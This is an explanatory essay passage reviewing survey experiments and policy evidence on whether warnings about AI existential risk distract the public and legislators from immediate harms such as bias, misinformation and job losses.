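Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts ordinary people from AI's immediate harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits,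 while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones.

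One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three would appear statistically significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the result just missed significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

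The experiments are good evidence against the simple claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about deepfakes. They cannot show the effect of years of news coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered straight away. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas legislators and foundations have to divide limited time and money between them.

Two other sources suggest that warnings of catastrophe are unlikely to distract the public from other AI risks. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about others too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for campaign groups or think tanks, found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action, but that concern rose when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental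 health. If warnings of extinction have little effect on the public, they can hardly distract it from other risks. They could still distract a small number of officials, even if most voters ignored them.

Laws passed so far give mixed evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, but Britain and the European Union passed rules against AI-generated abuse images during the years when fear of extinction was most prominent. Governments can therefore act on present harms while extinction is being debated, but these laws don't show how much more they would have done without that debate. Finding out would require comparing how legislators and funders divided their time and money before and after 2023, which surveys of newspaper readers don't measure.
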